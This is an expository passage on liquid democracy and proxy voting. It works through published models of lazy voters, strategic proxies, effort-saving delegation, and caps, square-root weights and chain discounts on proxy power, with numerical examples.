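In the union example, the members at 1, 3, 6 and 7 can attend, and ties go to the lower position, so the result is 3. The member at 6 can leave without changing the result, because the median of 1, 3 and 7 is still 3. The member at 1 can then do the same, followed by the member at 7. But once the member at 3 is alone, the member at 1 can come back and win the tie, and the member at 3 has no reason to stay. The final result is 1, although the median of the whole membership is 5.

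The general proof follows the same steps. If the number of active voters is even, anyone above the median can leave without changing the result, and if it is odd and at least three, anyone below the median can do so. No group of two or more is therefore stable. A lone voter is stable only if nobody lower could join and win the tie, so that voter must be the lowest member.

Suppose opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1 and nine random members could attend. If the lowest decides, the loss is 0.67, compared with 0.09 if all nine vote and 0.33 for one member picked at random. The loss grows with the number who could attend, because the lowest of many people is more extreme. (Cohensius and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round just before their proof, but their summary of results has it right.)

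With proxies, one voter also remains, but it is J, the available member closest to the true median. J wins whenever J is active, whoever else attends, so J gains by joining. The others then leave because they cannot change the result. In the union, the member at 6 ends up casting every vote and the result is 6, the same as when all four attend.

The effective number of votes is then 1, yet the loss with nine available members is still 1/55, or about 0.02. When positions lie on a line, delegations only have to identify the member closest to the median, and one ballot is enough to express that member's view. The other members can still check the lone proxy, because anyone closer to the median can join and win. This works only if members know where the others stand. If the member at 6 stays home, wrongly believing that somebody closer to the median of 5 is attending, the result moves to 3 or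 7, twice as far from the median.

Under the mean rule without proxies, lazy bias has no effect, because every vote moves the mean unless the voter stands exactly on it. With proxies and evenly spread opinions, an active voter between two others doesn't affect the result, so only the two outermost voters keep voting. In the union, these are the members at 1 and 7, who hold 40% and 60% of the votes. The result is 4.6, the same as with all four voting. If the member at 1 abstained, the member at 7 would hold every vote and the result would be 7, so the member at 1 keeps voting.

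More people vote when opinions cluster around a peak. A voter on the slope has more members on the side facing the peak, so by joining, this voter takes more delegations from the active neighbour nearer the peak than from the one further out. This pulls the result outwards, towards the voter's own position. Cohensius and colleagues show that everyone may then stay active. If opinions cluster at the two ends instead, they find that at most two voters stay active on each side of the result, and they compare each pair to a moderate and an extreme party.

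On many yes-or-no questions, the best active voter already decides the results, so the others can stay home without changing them. But this means one person's judgement replaces a majority's, which raised the share of wrong answers from 0.03% to 0.65% in the earlier calculation with 101 active voters.

Without proxies, every available member has a reason to vote if there are enough questions, because each will cast the deciding vote on at least one. The proof requires far more than n × 2ⁿ⁺¹ questions for n available members, and that formula gives about 9,000 for nine members and 88 million for 21. With a realistic number of questions, there may be several equilibria, and their results can be far from what the membership wants. Lazy bias could therefore make direct voting much less accurate than the 0.03% figure suggests.

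### Shifting position to win followers

The results so far assume that everyone states their position truthfully. In *Proxy Manipulation for Better Outcomes*, Bielous and Meir study who would gain by lying under the median rule. Followers would not, because a follower can change the winner only by moving the median, and can move it only by claiming to be on the other side of it, which pushes the median away from their true position. A follower therefore does best by naming the nearest proxy, as Cohensius and colleagues had assumed.

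Proxies can gain, however. Suppose the union's members are again spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the only two proxies have true positions of 3 and 8.

| Move | Announced positions | Result | Backing for the winner | Distance from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 3 and 8 | 3 | 55% | 2 |
| The proxy at 8 announces 6.5 | 3 and 6.5 | 6.5 | 52.5% | 1.5 |
| The proxy at 3 announces 4 | 4 and 6.5 | 4 | 52.5% | 1 |
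| The first proxy moves to 5.5 | 4 and 5.5 | 5.5 | 52.5% | 0.5 |

Each move gives the proxy who makes it a better result and brings the result closer to what the members want. A winner can sometimes move back a little. For example, after winning with 6.5, the first proxy could move to 6.9 and still beat the proxy at 3. But the result is still closer to the median than it was before that proxy took the lead.

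This competition only happens when there are proxies on both sides of the median. If the only proxies stood at 6, 7 and 8, the result would be 6, and none of them would want to move it lower. Dishonesty can therefore make the result more accurate when proxies stand on both sides, but not when they all stand on one side.

The result doesn't always reach the median. Bielous and Meir construct a case with a median of 0 in which each move brings the result closer by only half as much as the move before, so the result ends up swinging between −0.5 and 0.5. If positions have to be whole numbers, each move brings the result at least 1 closer, and it does reach the median as long as no proxy announces a position on the other side of it.

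*Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line*, the longer version of the study, includes a case where proxies on the left announce positions on the right. Three proxies stand at −13, one at −11 and one at 12, and four followers stand at 0, 1, 5 and 5. The median of all nine is 0, and if the proxies announce their true positions, the result is −11. After a series of strategic moves, the result settles at 5. That is closer to the median, but the total distance between the members and the result rises from 84 to 86. The example depends on some odd choices, though. When the proxy at 12 takes the lead by announcing 10, one of the proxies at −13 responds by announcing 9, although −9 would also have won and is much closer to its true position.

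Proxies may cross the median by accident if they don't know where the followers stand. In another example from the longer paper, proxies at −30 and 90 know only each other's positions and who is winning. The followers are at −50, 0 and 10, so the median is 0 and the honest result is −30. Since −30 won, both proxies know that the median is below 30, the midpoint between them. The proxy at 90 can therefore safely announce 29, which wins. The proxy at −30 can then infer that the median is above −0.5, and announces 25, which can't give it a worse result than 29. Neither proxy then has a safe move that changes the result, so it stays at 25. This is slightly closer to the median than −30, but the total distance has risen from 210 to 235.

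The proxy at −30 could have done much better by announcing −0.5 instead of 25. Announcing 25 risked a result about 55 points worse than necessary, because an announcement close to −30 would have won if the median had been just above −0.5. Announcing −0.5 would have limited that risk to 29.5 points and made the result −0.5, almost exactly the median. The longer paper proves that proxies who always limit their greatest possible regret in this way don't cross the median, and that the result then approaches the median if their moves don't become too small.

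All these results assume that proxies vote as they announced. If the proxy at 8 could announce 6.5, collect 52.5% of the votes and then vote for 8, the result would be 8, which is further from 5 than the honest result. The benefit of competition between proxies therefore depends on followers being able to see how their proxy voted, or on a rule that binds proxies to their announcements.

### Delegating to save effort

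Members may also delegate because voting well takes work. Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner (2018), in *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, model a choice between two options in which each voter wants their own ballot to be right for them. A voter who votes in person gets their own accuracy minus an amount for the effort, while one who delegates gets the accuracy of whoever finally casts the vote, with nothing subtracted. If the delegation ends in a loop, the voter gets 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss.

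Suppose Hana's accuracy is 0.8 and Ivo's is 0.7, they want the same thing, and voting lowers the voter's own payoff by 0.15. The table lists Hana's payoff first, then Ivo's.

| | Ivo votes | Ivo delegates to Hana |
|---|---|---|
| Hana votes | 0.65 and 0.55 | 0.65 and 0.80 |
| Hana delegates to Ivo | 0.70 and 0.55 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

Hana and Ivo each prefer to leave the work to the other but would rather vote than end up in a loop, so there are two equilibria. In one, Hana votes for both. In the other, Ivo votes for both even though he is less accurate, because the effort Hana saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses.

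If the two might want different things, the proxy's accuracy counts for less. With probability a of voting for what they want themselves, and probability s of wanting the same as the follower, the proxy serves the follower with probability

as + (1 − a)(1 − s)

A proxy with an accuracy of 0.9 who shares the follower's aims 80% of the time gives the follower an effective accuracy of 0.74. A voter with an accuracy of 0.75 does better to vote if voting takes no effort, and to delegate if the effort is equivalent to a 0.05 loss of accuracy.

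Group decisions can be very inaccurate at equilibrium. Suppose one member is right 52% of the time without any effort, and all the others are always right if they make an effort that lowers their payoff by 0.49. Each of them gets 0.51 from voting and 0.52 from delegating to the first member, so they all delegate and the group is right 52% of the time. One volunteer could make the group right every time, but would be slightly worse off.

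Bloembergen and colleagues also simulated networks of 250 voters with an average accuracy of 0.75 who all want the same thing. When voters could revise their choices in turn, every simulation ended with a single proxy, with an accuracy of about 0.89, casting all the votes. Each voter's ballot became more accurate, but the group became less accurate, because 250 such voters voting directly are almost certain to be right, while the proxy is only about as accurate as five of them voting directly.

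When all voters chose at once and voting cost nothing, average accuracy rose with the number of neighbours, but the probability of a correct majority fell. A small voting cost of about 0.025 left up to half of the voters in delegation loops. With such a cost, voters do not always delegate to someone more accurate. For example, two voters with accuracies of 0.76 and 0.75 delegate to each other, because each prefers the other's accuracy to their own minus the cost of voting.

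Loops do much less damage if a delegation takes effect only when the member doesn't vote. In *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, Brill, Colley and colleagues (2026) model members who each name a fallback proxy and vote in person with some fixed probability. Two like-minded members who each vote 30% of the time have a reason to name each other, because each of their votes then counts in 51% of decisions. Brill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every group of members connected by delegations contains exactly one loop in equilibrium. Some cases with as few as three voters have no equilibrium, but all 20,000 simulated cases reached one.

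At very low turnout, a loop has to be long to be useful. If members each vote in 9% of decisions, a loop of two gets their votes counted in 17% of decisions and a loop of ten in 61%. When anyone in the loop of ten votes, nearly two thirds of the time only one person does, and that person casts all ten votes. These figures assume that members take part independently, so friends who tend to skip the same votes would gain less.

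### Members who care about the group's decision

Voters in the model of Bloembergen and colleagues care about their own ballot, so they ignore how the concentration of votes affects the group. *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes* (Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that voting takes no effort and that members want the group to be right, apart from some partisans who always want the same option.

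The best equilibrium with delegation is provably at least as accurate as the best one without it. Members who may delegate can still do everything they could do before, so their best joint plan is at least as accurate. That plan is an equilibrium because the members want the same thing and none of them can improve on it alone. The result also holds when nobody knows who the partisans are.

If there is one expert and everyone else is equally competent, only a few members should delegate. Dhillon and colleagues calculate ideal voting weights with the formula from Strnad's analysis, then divide the expert's weight by an ordinary member's and round down. Among equilibria where members' private information doesn't affect whether they delegate, the best one gives the expert that many votes, up to a bare majority. If the expert's competence is 0.7 and everyone else's is 0.6, the ratio is 2.09, so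 the expert should have two votes and exactly one member should delegate, whether the group has 9 members or 9,000.

There are also worse equilibria. In a group of nine, the probabilities of a correct result are:

| Choices | Probability of a correct result | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| One member delegates to the expert, and the others vote | 75.9% | yes |
| Everybody votes | 75.7% | no |
| Two members delegate to the expert, and the other six form pairs in which one votes for both | 72.0% | yes |
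| Everybody delegates to the expert | 70.0% | yes |
| Everybody, including the expert, delegates to the same ordinary member | 60.0% | yes |

In the third case, a member who took back their vote and cast it in person would lower the group's accuracy to between 71.7% and 71.9%. The pairs balance the expert's extra weight, so once the others have delegated too much, each member who has delegated does best to leave their vote with their proxy. In the last two cases, nobody can change the result alone. The over-delegation that Mooers and colleagues saw in the laboratory can therefore persist even among people who calculate correctly.

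Coordinating is easy if the expert's ideal weight is larger than everyone else's combined, because delegating to the expert is then a good choice whatever the others do. But this condition fails in all but small groups. For example, an expert with a competence of 0.9 outweighs five members with a competence of 0.6, but not six.

### Reasons to refuse a delegated vote

An expert who wants the group to be right has a reason to turn down delegations. If a second of the eight ordinary members delegates, accuracy falls from 75.9% to 74.1%. Refusing the second delegation helps only if that member then votes in person. If the member stays away, accuracy is about 74% whether or not the expert accepts the delegation, so an expert in a body with low turnout has little reason to refuse.

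A proxy who only wants to win may also be better off without an extra vote. *Incentivising Participation in Liquid Democracy with Breadth-First Delegation* (Kotsialou and Riley, 2018) finds this problem in systems where members rank several proxies. A ranking keeps votes from being lost when a proxy doesn't vote, which is why Li and Pournaras also tested it. The usual rule follows a member's first choice, then that person's first choice, and so on. It turns to a lower choice only when a path leads to a dead end or back to someone already on it.

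In their example, with names invented here, Sara votes no and Rob votes yes. Paul ranks Quinn first and Rob second as proxies, and Quinn ranks Tina first and Sara second. Tina neither votes nor delegates, so Quinn's vote goes to Sara, and Paul's goes to her through Quinn. The result is 3 to 1 for no.

Now Tina delegates, ranking Paul first and Rob second. Her vote passes to Paul and then to Quinn, who can't send it back to her, so it goes to Sara. But Quinn's own vote now goes to Tina and then to Paul, who can't send it back to Quinn and passes it to Rob. Paul's vote goes through Quinn and Tina and also ends with Rob. Sara has gained Tina's vote but lost two others, so Rob wins 3 to 2.

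Kotsialou and Riley propose searching for the shortest path first, so a member's own choices of proxy come before those proxies' choices. Under this rule Paul's vote goes to Rob and Quinn's to Sara, which gives a 2 to 2 tie before Tina delegates. Her vote then goes straight to Rob, who wins 3 to 2. Kotsialou and Riley prove that under their rule receiving a delegated vote never leaves a proxy worse off.

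## Rules that limit a proxy's power, and what they cost in accuracy

Few proxies refuse votes voluntarily, so a body that worries about over-powerful proxies has to limit them by rule. The simplest rule is a cap on the number of votes one proxy may cast. The body must also decide what happens to votes above the cap, and at low turnout this decision can matter more than the size of the cap.

### GreedyCap

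Kahng and colleagues, who proved that every useful local rule does harm in some network, also designed a central rule that avoids the harm. They call it GreedyCap. The organisers need to know which neighbours each member approves, meaning whom the member recognises as clearly more competent, but they don't need anyone's competence as a number. They repeat three steps until nobody is left:

1. Find the member whom the most remaining members approve.
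2. Let those approvers delegate to this member until the proxy's weight reaches the cap.
3. Set aside the proxy and everyone who has just delegated.

Suppose a club has nine members and nobody may hold more than three votes, including their own. Five members approve Anna and four approve Ben, including two who approve both. Anna and Ben approve nobody. Anna comes first, and two of her approvers delegate to her. Two of Ben's remaining approvers then delegate to him, and the other three members vote for themselves. The weights are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the effective number of votes is 3.9. Without a cap, Anna could hold six votes and Ben three, for an effective number of 1.8.

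GreedyCap does no harm and has positive gain if every competence lies between β and 1 − β, for some fixed β above zero, and the cap grows more slowly than √(log n). (The theorem also requires the cap to grow without limit, but the proof never uses this, so a constant cap of two or three votes works as well.)

The proof depends on how close a direct vote would be. If the expected number of correct votes is more than n/log n away from half, the outcome is practically certain, and delegation can't make it noticeably worse. If the vote is closer and many members delegate, each delegated vote gains at least α in competence, which raises the average clearly above one half. If few delegate, the variance hardly changes, because no weight exceeds the cap. These last two cases cover every level of delegation only if the square of the cap grows more slowly than log n.

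For a million members, √(log n) is 3.7, and for eight billion it is 4.8. The condition concerns growth and doesn't fix a cap for any one body, but much larger caps do fail. Suppose 2,000 of a million members have a competence of 0.4 and all approve one person, whose competence is 0.6. The other members are competent enough that the expected total of correct votes is 1,000 above half. A direct vote is then right 98% of the time. If all 2,000 delegate, accuracy falls to about 86%, although the proxy holds only 0.2% of the votes. With a cap of 20, only 19 of them could delegate, and accuracy would hardly change.

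The limits on competence are necessary too. Kahng and colleagues give an example in which k members are always right, k − 1 are always wrong, and two others have competences of 1/3 and 2/3. Direct voting succeeds if either of these two is right, which happens with probability 7/9. If the weaker one delegates to the stronger, the probability of success falls to 2/3. Even with a cap of two votes per person, delegation therefore lowers accuracy by 1/9, however large k is.

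### Members whom the cap turns away

GreedyCap assumes that members who can't delegate will vote. In the star with 101 members and a cap of three, two members delegate to the centre and the other 98 have to vote directly. If they do, the result is almost certainly right. If they stay at home, the centre casts the only three votes, and the group is right 80% of the time, the same as without a cap.

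Brubach, Ballarin and Nazeer (2022), in *Characterizing Properties and Trade-offs of Centralized Delegation Mechanisms in Liquid Democracy*, prove that no rule can both cap a proxy's votes below the size of the whole membership and guarantee members the right to delegate. In a group of two, for example, a cap of one vote stops either member from delegating to the other. The organisers can ask members whose delegations are rejected to vote, ignore them, or let everyone file a backup ballot in advance.

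A member who can't delegate to a proxy because of the cap can also find out how the proxy is voting and cast the same ballot. Gölz and colleagues take this objection to caps from earlier work on the LiquidFeedback platform, and add that copying would leave super-voters as powerful as before but harder to see. Copying takes about as much effort as voting, though, so it suits active members better than absent ones.

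### A share of the members or a share of the votes cast

Many bodies would express a cap as a percentage, and at low turnout it matters whether that is a percentage of the members or of the votes cast. In the association of 10,000, 1,200 people cast 2,000 votes, and one of them holds 501. A cap of 5% of the members allows 500 votes, so this proxy loses one. A cap of 5% of the votes cast allows only 78 rather than 100, because discarding the surplus also reduces the total.

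The table assumes, as before, that every voter is right 55% of the time.

| Rule | Votes the largest proxy casts | Share of votes cast | Effective number of votes | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 501 | 25% | 16 | 55% |
| 5% of members | 500 | 25% | 16 | 55% |
| 5% of votes cast | 78 | 4.9% | 304 | 97% |
| No delegation | 1 | 0.1% | 1,200 | over 99.9% |

The two caps are the same only if every member votes or delegates. With a cap on the share of votes cast, nobody knows the limit until voting closes, so members can't tell whether their delegation will count. If fewer than 20 people vote, somebody must exceed a 5% cap.

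### Naming several proxies

Gölz and colleagues prefer to spread votes among proxies without refusing any member's delegation. Members may name two or more people they trust, and a central program picks one for each member. The program first maximizes the number of votes that count, then minimizes the largest weight any proxy holds.

To estimate the effect, they model members who join one at a time. Each new member delegates with probability d and otherwise votes. A member who delegates names k earlier members, choosing each with probability proportional to (1 + delegations already received)^γ. When k = 1 and γ = 0, this is the upward delegation process of Berinsky and colleagues, and the largest voting weight grows as a power of the number of members.

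With two names and γ = 0, the largest weight is about log₂(log t) plus a constant, where t is the number of members. The gap is doubly exponential because reversing two logarithms takes two exponentials. The proof uses a simple program that sends each new vote to whichever of the two possible proxies has fewer votes, so a heavy proxy gains a vote only when both names lead to heavy proxies. This happens to 1% of new delegators if heavy proxies hold 10% of the votes, and to 0.01% if they hold 1%.

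The constant can be large when turnout is low. If 90% of members delegate, the average proxy holds ten votes whatever the program does. Solving the equations in the proof for 10,000 members gives roughly these figures:

| Delegation rate (all members) | Largest weight, one name | Largest weight, two names | Effective number, one name | Effective number, two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 113 | 8 or 9 | 1,020 | 3,300 |
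| 90% | 4,100 | 130 | 4.7 | 200 |

Spreading votes more evenly lowers the average competence behind them, because in this model proxies with fewer votes tend to be less competent. It still improves accuracy in the earlier example, where competences ranged from 0.45 to 0.65 and upward delegation at a rate of 90% was right about 72% of the time. With 200 effective votes, an average competence of 58% would be enough to be right about 99% of the time.

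Gölz and colleagues also ran simulations with 5,000 members, averaged over 100 runs. Letting delegating members name two proxies lowered the largest weight considerably for values of γ up to 1, and allowing a third name added little. Much of the benefit remained when only some of them gave two names. But at γ = 2, 98.8% of delegating members named the most powerful proxy twice, so the program had no choice to make for them. The exponent γ plays the same part as the popularity effect in the Aarau simulations, where the plausible range went up to about 1.5. The rule may therefore fail on platforms where popularity most affects which proxy members choose, unless those platforms hide the delegation counts.

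The program that assigns proxies can also decide the outcome. Suppose one person votes yes, another votes no, and a third names both as possible proxies. Assigning the third person's vote to either one gives a largest weight of two, so the program's choice decides the result. Brubach and colleagues call such a rule arbitrary. They also show that a member who switches to proxies more favourable to an option can reduce that option's expected share.

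To address suspicion of bias, Gölz and colleagues would have the program assign proxies before anyone votes and let members who dislike their assignment vote in person. They would not require anyone to name two possible proxies, since members might add a very popular person who is unlikely to receive their vote.

### Square-root weights

Meir proposes making each additional follower count for less by setting a proxy's weight to the square root of their number of followers. A proxy with 25 followers has a weight of 5, while two proxies with 12 followers each have a combined weight of about 6.9. Taken literally, the formula gives an active voter without followers no weight, so the calculations below use the square root of all the votes a person holds, including their own.

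Meir names the rule after Lionel Penrose, whose square-root law concerns bodies such as the EU Council, where one minister votes for a whole country. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) explains that weights proportional to the square root of the population, with a suitable majority threshold, give every EU citizen the same voting power. The larger weight makes up for the fact that citizens of a large country have less influence over how their own minister votes. This justification doesn't carry over to proxies, because followers don't vote on what their proxy should do. Meir offers no theorem or test for the proposal.

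Square-root weights can cancel the correction that delegation is meant to make to biased turnout, because they favour the side with more people voting in person. In the electorate where 60% prefer A, 12 of A's supporters and 16 of B's vote out of every 100 members. If half of the absent members on each side delegate and every vote counts equally, A wins by 36 to 28. With square-root weights, if A's 24 delegating members all choose the same proxy and B's 12 choose different ones, A gets 11 + 5 = 16 and B gets 4 + 12√2, or about 21. Even if A's delegations were spread evenly over its 12 active voters, A would get 20.8 and B would still win narrowly.

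### One proxy with several accounts

A proxy with 100 votes has a square-root weight of 10. If the same person opens a second account and persuades half the followers to move to it, the two accounts have a combined weight of 14.1. In general, v votes spread evenly over k accounts have a weight of

√(kv)

Under a square-root rule, a proxy with 100 delegated votes has a voting weight of 10, but can increase it by splitting the votes evenly among several accounts. Ten accounts give a total weight of 31.6, and a hundred give the full 100. Splitting also gets around a cap, since each new account has its own allowance. If all delegated votes count in full, splitting them gains nothing.

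The organisers therefore have to make sure that each account belongs to a different person. A professional body can check accounts against its membership register. This is much harder in the blockchain organisations, where one person can hold many addresses, and an owner of a million tokens could split them between addresses without asking any followers to move. A capped or square-root rule is of little use there without proof of identity.

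Identity checks don't stop a proxy from asking real friends to take some of the followers and vote the same way. The weights then look well spread, but all of the group's votes are still wrong whenever the proxy is. A rule based only on the number of followers can't distinguish such a group from the independent small proxies that Meir wants to encourage.

### Discounts along a chain

In April 2009 Facebook let its users vote on new terms of use and promised to be bound by the result if 30% of about 200 million active users took part, but only about 600,000 did. In *Viscous Democracy for Social Networks* (2011), Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues start from this failure and propose transitive delegation in which a vote loses strength each time it is passed on. If a fraction α survives each step, a proxy's weight is the sum of α^length over all the delegation chains that end with them, counting their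 own vote as a chain of length 0.

In the earlier venue example, Carla delegates to Ben, Ben to Anna, and David to Eva. With α = 1/2, Anna has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75, and Eva has 1.5. With α = 1, the rule is ordinary transitive delegation, and with α = 0, only the votes of people who vote in person count.

Boldi and colleagues argue that people may trust a contact without trusting that contact's contacts. Brubach and colleagues quote an example from *Der Spiegel*. Members of the Pirate Party gave their votes to Martin Haase, a professor and one of the party's super-voters, because they expected him to support a basic income. He passed the votes on to someone who voted against it, and about 50 members promptly withdrew their delegations.

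Discounts work well against long chains. In the upward model with a delegation rate of 90%, α = 1/2 makes the most competent member's expected weight grow like n^0.45 instead of n^0.9. With 10,000 members, that weight falls from about 4,100 votes to 71, or 4% of the discounted total. But discounts don't stop a proxy with many direct followers from dominating. A proxy with 100 direct followers has a weight of 51 at α = 1/2 and still decides alone if nobody else votes.

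Armstrong, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon's *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (2024) examines which discount on delegated votes makes a group most accurate. The discount multiplies a vote's weight by α each time the vote is passed on. In one example, Anna holds five votes, including her own, through a chain of delegations, and two other proxies have one follower each. Without a discount, Anna decides alone. Once α falls below 0.848, any two of the three proxies can outvote the third.

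| Competence of Anna and of the other two | No discount | α below 0.848 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 | 90% | 59% |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 | 90% | 93% |

(Armstrong and colleagues print 77% instead of 59%, but the three competences give 0.592.)

An intermediate discount can also be best. Suppose six proxies with a competence of 0.8 have four direct followers each, and three proxies with a competence of 0.5 each stand at the end of a chain of 30 people. The group is right about 55% of the time without a discount and 91% of the time if delegated votes don't count. For α between 0.25 and 0.5 it is right 94% of the time, because the three weaker proxies together then have less voting weight than two of the better ones.

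In simulated networks, mostly of 100 voters, Armstrong and colleagues found that α = 1 (no discount) was usually best when average competence was below one half. Above one half, the best α was usually between 0 and 0.5, and the right discount improved accuracy by up to 10 to 20% over ordinary transitive delegation. When the best α is near 0, delegated votes hardly count, so some of this gain comes from delegators effectively abstaining.

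Armstrong and colleagues accept that discounts depart from "one person, one vote" and advise using them for predictions and recommendations, but not where equality is essential. Discounts hurt absent members most, because a member who copies a proxy's ballot and casts it in person keeps a full vote, while one who delegates loses part of it. Without a discount, delegating a whole vote has the same effect as copying the proxy's ballot. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (2022) notes that this is no longer true when there is a penalty on the length of delegation chains.

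Boldi and colleagues also propose treating a member who neither votes nor delegates as equally likely to have named any of their contacts, and averaging the results. This makes everyone count to some extent, but it includes votes that nobody chose to give.

### Weights by competence

Some of the rules so far don't depend on how good a proxy is, and the others depend only on whether other people approve of the proxy. Zhang and Grossi (2021), in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, instead aim for the ideal weights from Strnad's analysis, which are proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)) for competence p. Members reach these weights by keeping part of their vote and dividing the rest among proxies.

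If three voters have competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the natural logarithms of their odds of being right are 2.197, 0.405 and 0.405. Scaling these to add up to three votes gives ideal weights of 2.19, 0.40 and 0.40. Each weaker voter therefore keeps 0.40 of a vote and gives 0.60 to the best voter, who then decides alone and is right 90% of the time. With equal votes, the majority would be right 79% of the time.

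Here one whole delegation would work just as well, since it also gives the best voter a majority. Fractional delegation helps when the ideal weights fall between whole numbers. Zhang and Grossi give an example with five voters whose competences are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. With ideal weights, the two experts decide when they agree and the other three decide when they don't, so the group is right 92.7% of the time. The best arrangement of whole votes gives 91.8%.

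Zhang and Grossi describe the fractions as probabilities of delegating but calculate accuracy from the average weights. If the two weaker voters in the first example drew lots to decide whether to delegate, both would keep their votes about 16% of the time, and the group would be right 88% of the time instead of 90%. To reach 90%, a voting system would have to count the fractions themselves.

The main obstacle is that a central organiser would have to estimate everybody's competence, because each share depends on the sum of all the logarithms. Strnad's partial abstention produces the same relative weights if all members know their own competence. Misjudging competence can distort the weights. In the easier dot task, participants were right 58% of the time and thought experts were right 70% of the time, so they would have given an expert 2.6 times an ordinary weight. Experts were actually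 right 63% of the time, which justifies only 1.6 times.

Zhang and Grossi study members who choose how to split their votes so that each member's own vote is as accurate as possible. The resulting equilibria are never worse for the group than those with whole votes, and are sometimes better, but can be just as bad.

### The rules applied to the same votes

Suppose a club has 40 members, of whom 11 vote and 29 delegate. Four proxies hold 16, 9, 4 and 4 votes, and the other seven voters have only their own. The cap in the table is four votes per voter, and any votes above it are not counted. The last two columns give the probability of a correct result, first if everybody is right 60% of the time and then if the four proxies are right 80% of the time. A coin toss settles ties.

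| Rule | Largest share | Effective number of votes | Everyone at 60% | Proxies at 80%, others at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every delegated vote counts | 40% | 4.3 | 65% | 88% |
| Cap of four votes | 17% | 7.5 | 72% | 93% |
| Square root | 22% | 8.1 | 71% | 92% |
| One vote per active voter | 9% | 11 | 75% | 89% |
| All 40 members vote | 2.5% | 40 | about 90% | about 94% |

The largest share is smaller under the cap, but the effective number is higher under the square root, because the cap leaves four equally heavy proxies while the square root keeps the middle ones lighter. When the proxies know no more than anyone else, every extra vote they hold lowers accuracy, and the club does better to ignore delegations. When they are right 80% of the time, their ideal weight is 3.4 times that of the others, so a cap of four is close to the best rule. A cap of one or ten would not be, and to choose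 a good cap the organisers would have to know how often the proxies and the other members are right.

Both limits can give the wrong result when a vote is about preferences. If the two largest proxies and all their followers want a proposal and everyone else opposes it, 25 of the 40 members are in favour. The proposal passes by 25 to 15 when every delegated vote counts. It fails by 15 to 8 under the cap and by 11 to 7 under the square root.
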